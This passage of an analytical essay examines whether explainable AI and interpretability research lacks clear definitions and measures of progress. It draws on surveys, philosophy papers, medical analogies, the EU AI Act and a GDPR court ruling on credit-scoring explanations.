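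A paper can also make a falsifiable claim without a formal definition. If it claims that its explainer helps people find mislabeled images, an experiment can prove it wrong, whatever "interpretability" means. By the same count, 76% of the papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit like this, and 74% compared methods with existing ones. Researchers have refuted quite a few claims, for example by showing that some saliency maps barely change when the network is randomized. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) makes falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability and argues that the fit between an explanation and a model is well defined. But a good fit doesn't settle which explanation is right, as the tiny XOR network with over 45,000 explanations shows.

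The charge that results don't accumulate is harder to answer. If one team shows that its explainer wins a deletion test and another shows that users prefer a different one, nobody can say which team has made more progress. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of test is only part of the problem. It examines four gradient-based explainers that produce saliency maps and finds that each is based on a different idea of what an explanation is. The plain gradient treats an explanation as a fact about the model that anyone can calculate, while Integrated Gradients explains an input only relative to a reference point. The paper concludes that comparisons between such methods may be meaningless. This seems too pessimistic, because a lender can still test which of the four helps its loan officers most.

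Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, most of them academics. Fifteen (44.1%) hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. When asked why they had picked their method, 52.9% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% said it was popular, and 29.4% said rigorous research backed it. Even so, 76.5% said the method had helped significantly or moderately.

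These respondents weren't a random sample, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer. Even with a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 44.1% would be about 17 percentage points. Nine other respondents used only interpretable models, and three of them also hadn't known how to check quality, so the problem may not be limited to post-hoc methods.

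Many people couldn't judge explanations but still found them helpful. A developer who follows an explanation to a bug and fixes it has good reason to say that it helped, even without a general way to check explanations. But people can also be wrong about whether an explanation helped. In the beer-review experiment, many valued explanations that didn't make them more accurate.

### The comparison with deep learning

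One could reply that machine learning has often worked this way. Engineers built successful deep networks long before anyone could say why they worked, and the theory is still incomplete. Perhaps a good definition of explanation will also emerge once enough people have built useful explainers.

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress. In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. This was clearly a big improvement, even without a theory of why deep learning worked. Explainable AI has no agreed account of what it would mean for its methods to work, and more experience with explainers won't supply one unless people decide what to count as success.

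This answer is convincing for interpretability in general, but some parts of the field have a measure of progress. When *AxBench* scored methods for steering language models, sparse autoencoders lost to much simpler methods by a margin everyone could see. Researchers then tried to close the gap by improving the labels. Progress on accuracy works in roughly the same way, although a steering score covers only one use of interpretability.

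Moshkovitz and colleagues list an "ImageNet" for explainable AI among the open problems, but they don't want one universal benchmark for evaluating explanations with people, because tasks and audiences differ too much. They suggest checking, for one task at a time, whether an automated score predicts how much explanations help people. For instance, a lender could have loan officers look for errors in a model using five explainers. The lender could then use a deletion test to screen new explainers for the same job, but only if the officers had found more errors with the explainers that did well on that test.

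They also consider the objection that quick, unrigorous methods can help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years. They want the priorities to change, but they don't want anyone to stop developing methods. This is a fairly modest request, since three quarters of the papers already propose methods.

### Whether anyone needs interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Someone who proposes a formal definition, such as the number of features in a model, therefore has no adequate account of the concept to check it against.

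Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. If they treat interpretability as the problem to solve rather than as one possible solution, they may overlook better ones.

A lender that worries its model discriminates against women could run two tests without understanding how the model works. It could change the recorded sex on 10,000 applications, run the model again and count how many decisions change. This would miss a model that infers sex from other features, so the lender could also take borrowers with the same predicted risk and check whether women default less often than men. If they do, the model overestimates the risk of lending to women.

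Understanding how a model works may also fail to justify its answers. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper, recounts Krishnan's comparison with a person who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The description could be true and still give no reason to accept the answer, and the same applies to a trace of a neural network's calculations.

Krishnan concedes that she makes no "decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". Erasmus and colleagues are persuaded that there are other solutions, but don't think this makes defining interpretability pointless, especially when so many people confuse it with related ideas. They propose that interpreting means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. This clears up some of the confusion, but ease of understanding, like interpretability, has no unit of measurement.

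Mittelstadt says in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that understanding a model can also be valuable for its own sake, for instance in science. He agrees that interpretability may be irrelevant when errors do little harm or only predictive performance matters.

Krishnan's advice still works well in many cases, and it makes the missing definition less of a problem. For example, a lender that wants to prevent discrimination can measure discrimination without an agreed definition of interpretability.

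### What tested outcomes miss

Medicine has the best examples of doing without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done a lot of harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it from coming back. Trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked just as well. So one might think that a hospital should judge an AI model by whether it improves outcomes, not by whether anyone can understand it.

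*Stop comparing spells*, which defends understandable models in medicine, describes a hard case for its own position. One model predicts cardiac arrest from five measurements with a clear medical rationale, and catches 75% of cases. Another combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody can fully interpret, and catches 85%. Among 1,000 patients about to have a cardiac arrest, the second model would give a warning for 100 more than the first. Unless it also raised many more false alarms, it would be hard to tell those patients' families that the hospital preferred the first model because doctors could understand it.

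The paper's first reply is that such gaps often exist because nobody has put enough work into the understandable model. This is probably true in many cases, and Rudin's experience with simple models supports it. But the reply doesn't help when people have done that work and the gap remains.

A better reply is that tests find only the failures that someone thought to measure. For example, the pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. According to the magazine Nautilus, researchers caught the problem because they had also trained a rule-based system, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk. They concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same thing, although nobody could see it in them.

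Supporters of outcome testing could say that the hospital should have run a proper trial with deaths as the outcome, but a trial can miss this failure too. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma, and using the model raises their death rate by five percentage points because they no longer get intensive care, while everyone else's death rate falls by one point. The overall death rate falls by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points, so the trial would count as a success. Separate results for asthma patients would reveal the harm, but someone would first have to think of checking asthma, and reading the model's rules is a good way to get that idea.

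Reading a model doesn't guarantee that people will notice its errors either. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's weights were worse at noticing that its prices for odd layouts were far too high. More outcome data can also reveal failures even when nobody understands the mechanism. Doctors gave children aspirin for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness, by comparing sick children with healthy ones. Looking inside a model is therefore most useful for suggesting what to test.

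Whether a model helps patients also depends on what doctors do with it. A doctor who doesn't understand a warning may ignore it, so a less accurate model could save more lives if doctors used it better. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* argues that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it makes models less likely to work on new patients or worsens the decisions doctors make with them. Researchers can measure both, so they could settle many disputes about particular models by experiment. Blackman's review similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

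### Whether the field asks the wrong question

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by 49 researchers, argues that further attempts to reform explainable AI might only add to the confusion. It criticizes the use of post-hoc explanations of complex models to win users' trust.

The central argument concerns explanations that work as a second, simpler model. As Rudin also points out, such a model can't match the black box completely. Therefore, either it is unfaithful or its faithfulness is unknown, and in both cases users have no good reason to base their trust on it.

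This is a good argument against anyone who promises a simple and complete account of a complicated model. But it doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which aren't second models, and it leaves out explanations whose error is known. Suppose a lender approximates its neural network with a small decision tree, and the two agree on 970 of 1,000 new applications. By Hoeffding's inequality, they agree on at least 93% of similar applications, with 95% confidence. Engineers still build bridges using Newton's laws, which are slightly wrong, because they know the errors are tiny at ordinary speeds.

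Agreement on decisions doesn't prove that the tree uses the same features as the network, so the lender shouldn't tell applicants that it does. The tree could still help a loan officer predict which applications the network will refuse. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that approximations can improve doctors' working understanding of a black box, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify decisions. In studies so far, explanations have improved accuracy only slightly on average.

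The paper supports its case with Hoffman's review of 34 explainable AI systems from 2019 to 2021. Most gave users only shallow explanations. Interactive systems, which adapt to the user, did the most to help people make sense of the AI, but they were the least common. This is a fair criticism of what people had built by 2021, but it seems to be a reason to build more interactive systems rather than to give up on explaining black boxes.

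The paper instead proposes that experts verify an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify systems that perform well. It would keep technical analysis of how models work, as long as nobody presents the results as facts about the world, a practice that also worries Haufe and colleagues. Verification is an excellent idea where outcomes are available. But the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so experts have no outcomes for the people most likely to complain. A refused applicant would also learn from a certificate only that the model is usually right, not why it refused them.

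The conclusion is also limited because the paper follows DARPA in treating users' trust as the main purpose of explainable AI. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8% of respondents wanted explanations to enhance trust, but just as many wanted to understand patterns in data, and 52.9% wanted to debug or improve models. The paper accepts that explainers can be useful for debugging, so its argument is strongest against companies that use explanations to reassure customers.

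### Legal duties without a definition

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The same article requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, including the metrics, but it names no metric for transparency. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The Act gives no test for whether an explanation is clear and meaningful.

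*Explainability* in law could mean many things. Mittelstadt cites a report by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute that distinguishes six kinds of explanation, including explanations of who is responsible for a system, what data it used and how it affects society. Only one of the six covers the rationale for a decision. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* says that disagreement about the terms has led to disputes over how to turn these goals into concrete regulations.

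Legislators have also postponed some of the duties. Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in technical standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities. These delays affect all the requirements for high-risk systems, so they can't be attributed to the vagueness of "transparent".

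The regulation didn't change Article 86, so that article applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the current text. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that makes a decision has to explain it, using information that the system's provider supplies under Article 13. Until December 2027, a lender that buys its model may owe applicants an explanation while the seller has no duty under Article 13 to supply that information. The lender could also argue that it owes nothing yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then either. The Act also mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market by that date, unless their design changes significantly.

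The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law on privacy, has produced a clearer answer. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated credit check had rated her a bad risk. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what information she could demand.

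The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually used to turn her data into a credit rating. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be. A company that says the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

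The usual reply to the legal worry is that courts apply open standards all the time, as this ruling illustrates. Judges decide whether a particular driver took "reasonable care" or a seller acted in "good faith", although no law contains a formula for either, and later judges build on those decisions. The EU court specified the audience (the person affected) and the purpose (letting that person understand and contest the decision) without defining interpretability. It also ruled out explanations that are true but useless and those that don't describe what the company did.

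The reply is convincing when an explanation makes a checkable claim. If the lender tells an applicant that £45,000 of income would have been enough, a court's expert can run the model to check this. But if the lender names "the most important factor", two honest experts could disagree about whether it is right, because importance has no single definition. The court also didn't say which changes in the data a company must mention, so a company could still pick the ones that make it look best. Future rulings may settle this, but companies designing systems now can't wait for them.

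### Sciences with vague terms

A more general defence is that sciences often do well without precise definitions of their central terms. In 1948, the World Health Organization defined health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, a state that few people reach and nobody can measure. Biologists still argue about what a species is. Nobody calls medicine or biology quasi-scientific for this reason, so it seems unfair to say it about explainable AI.

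But doctors measure specific things, such as survival, pain and blood pressure, rather than health in general, and they have evidence of how these measures are related. For example, trials have shown that drugs that lower blood pressure also prevent strokes, so a doctor can use blood pressure as a proxy. When nobody has checked such a link, the proxy can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die.

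The comparison with medicine therefore holds when researchers measure a specific outcome, such as how well loan officers spot a model's errors or how often a monitor catches a program that cheats. They can make progress on these without agreeing on what interpretability is. The comparison fails when researchers report a deletion score or a count of features as if it were interpretability, without evidence that it helps anyone do a task. It also fails for general claims of interpretability, because a company can't get a drug approved for "improving health". The company has to say which disease the drug treats and in which patients, and show that those patients do better than similar patients who didn't take it.
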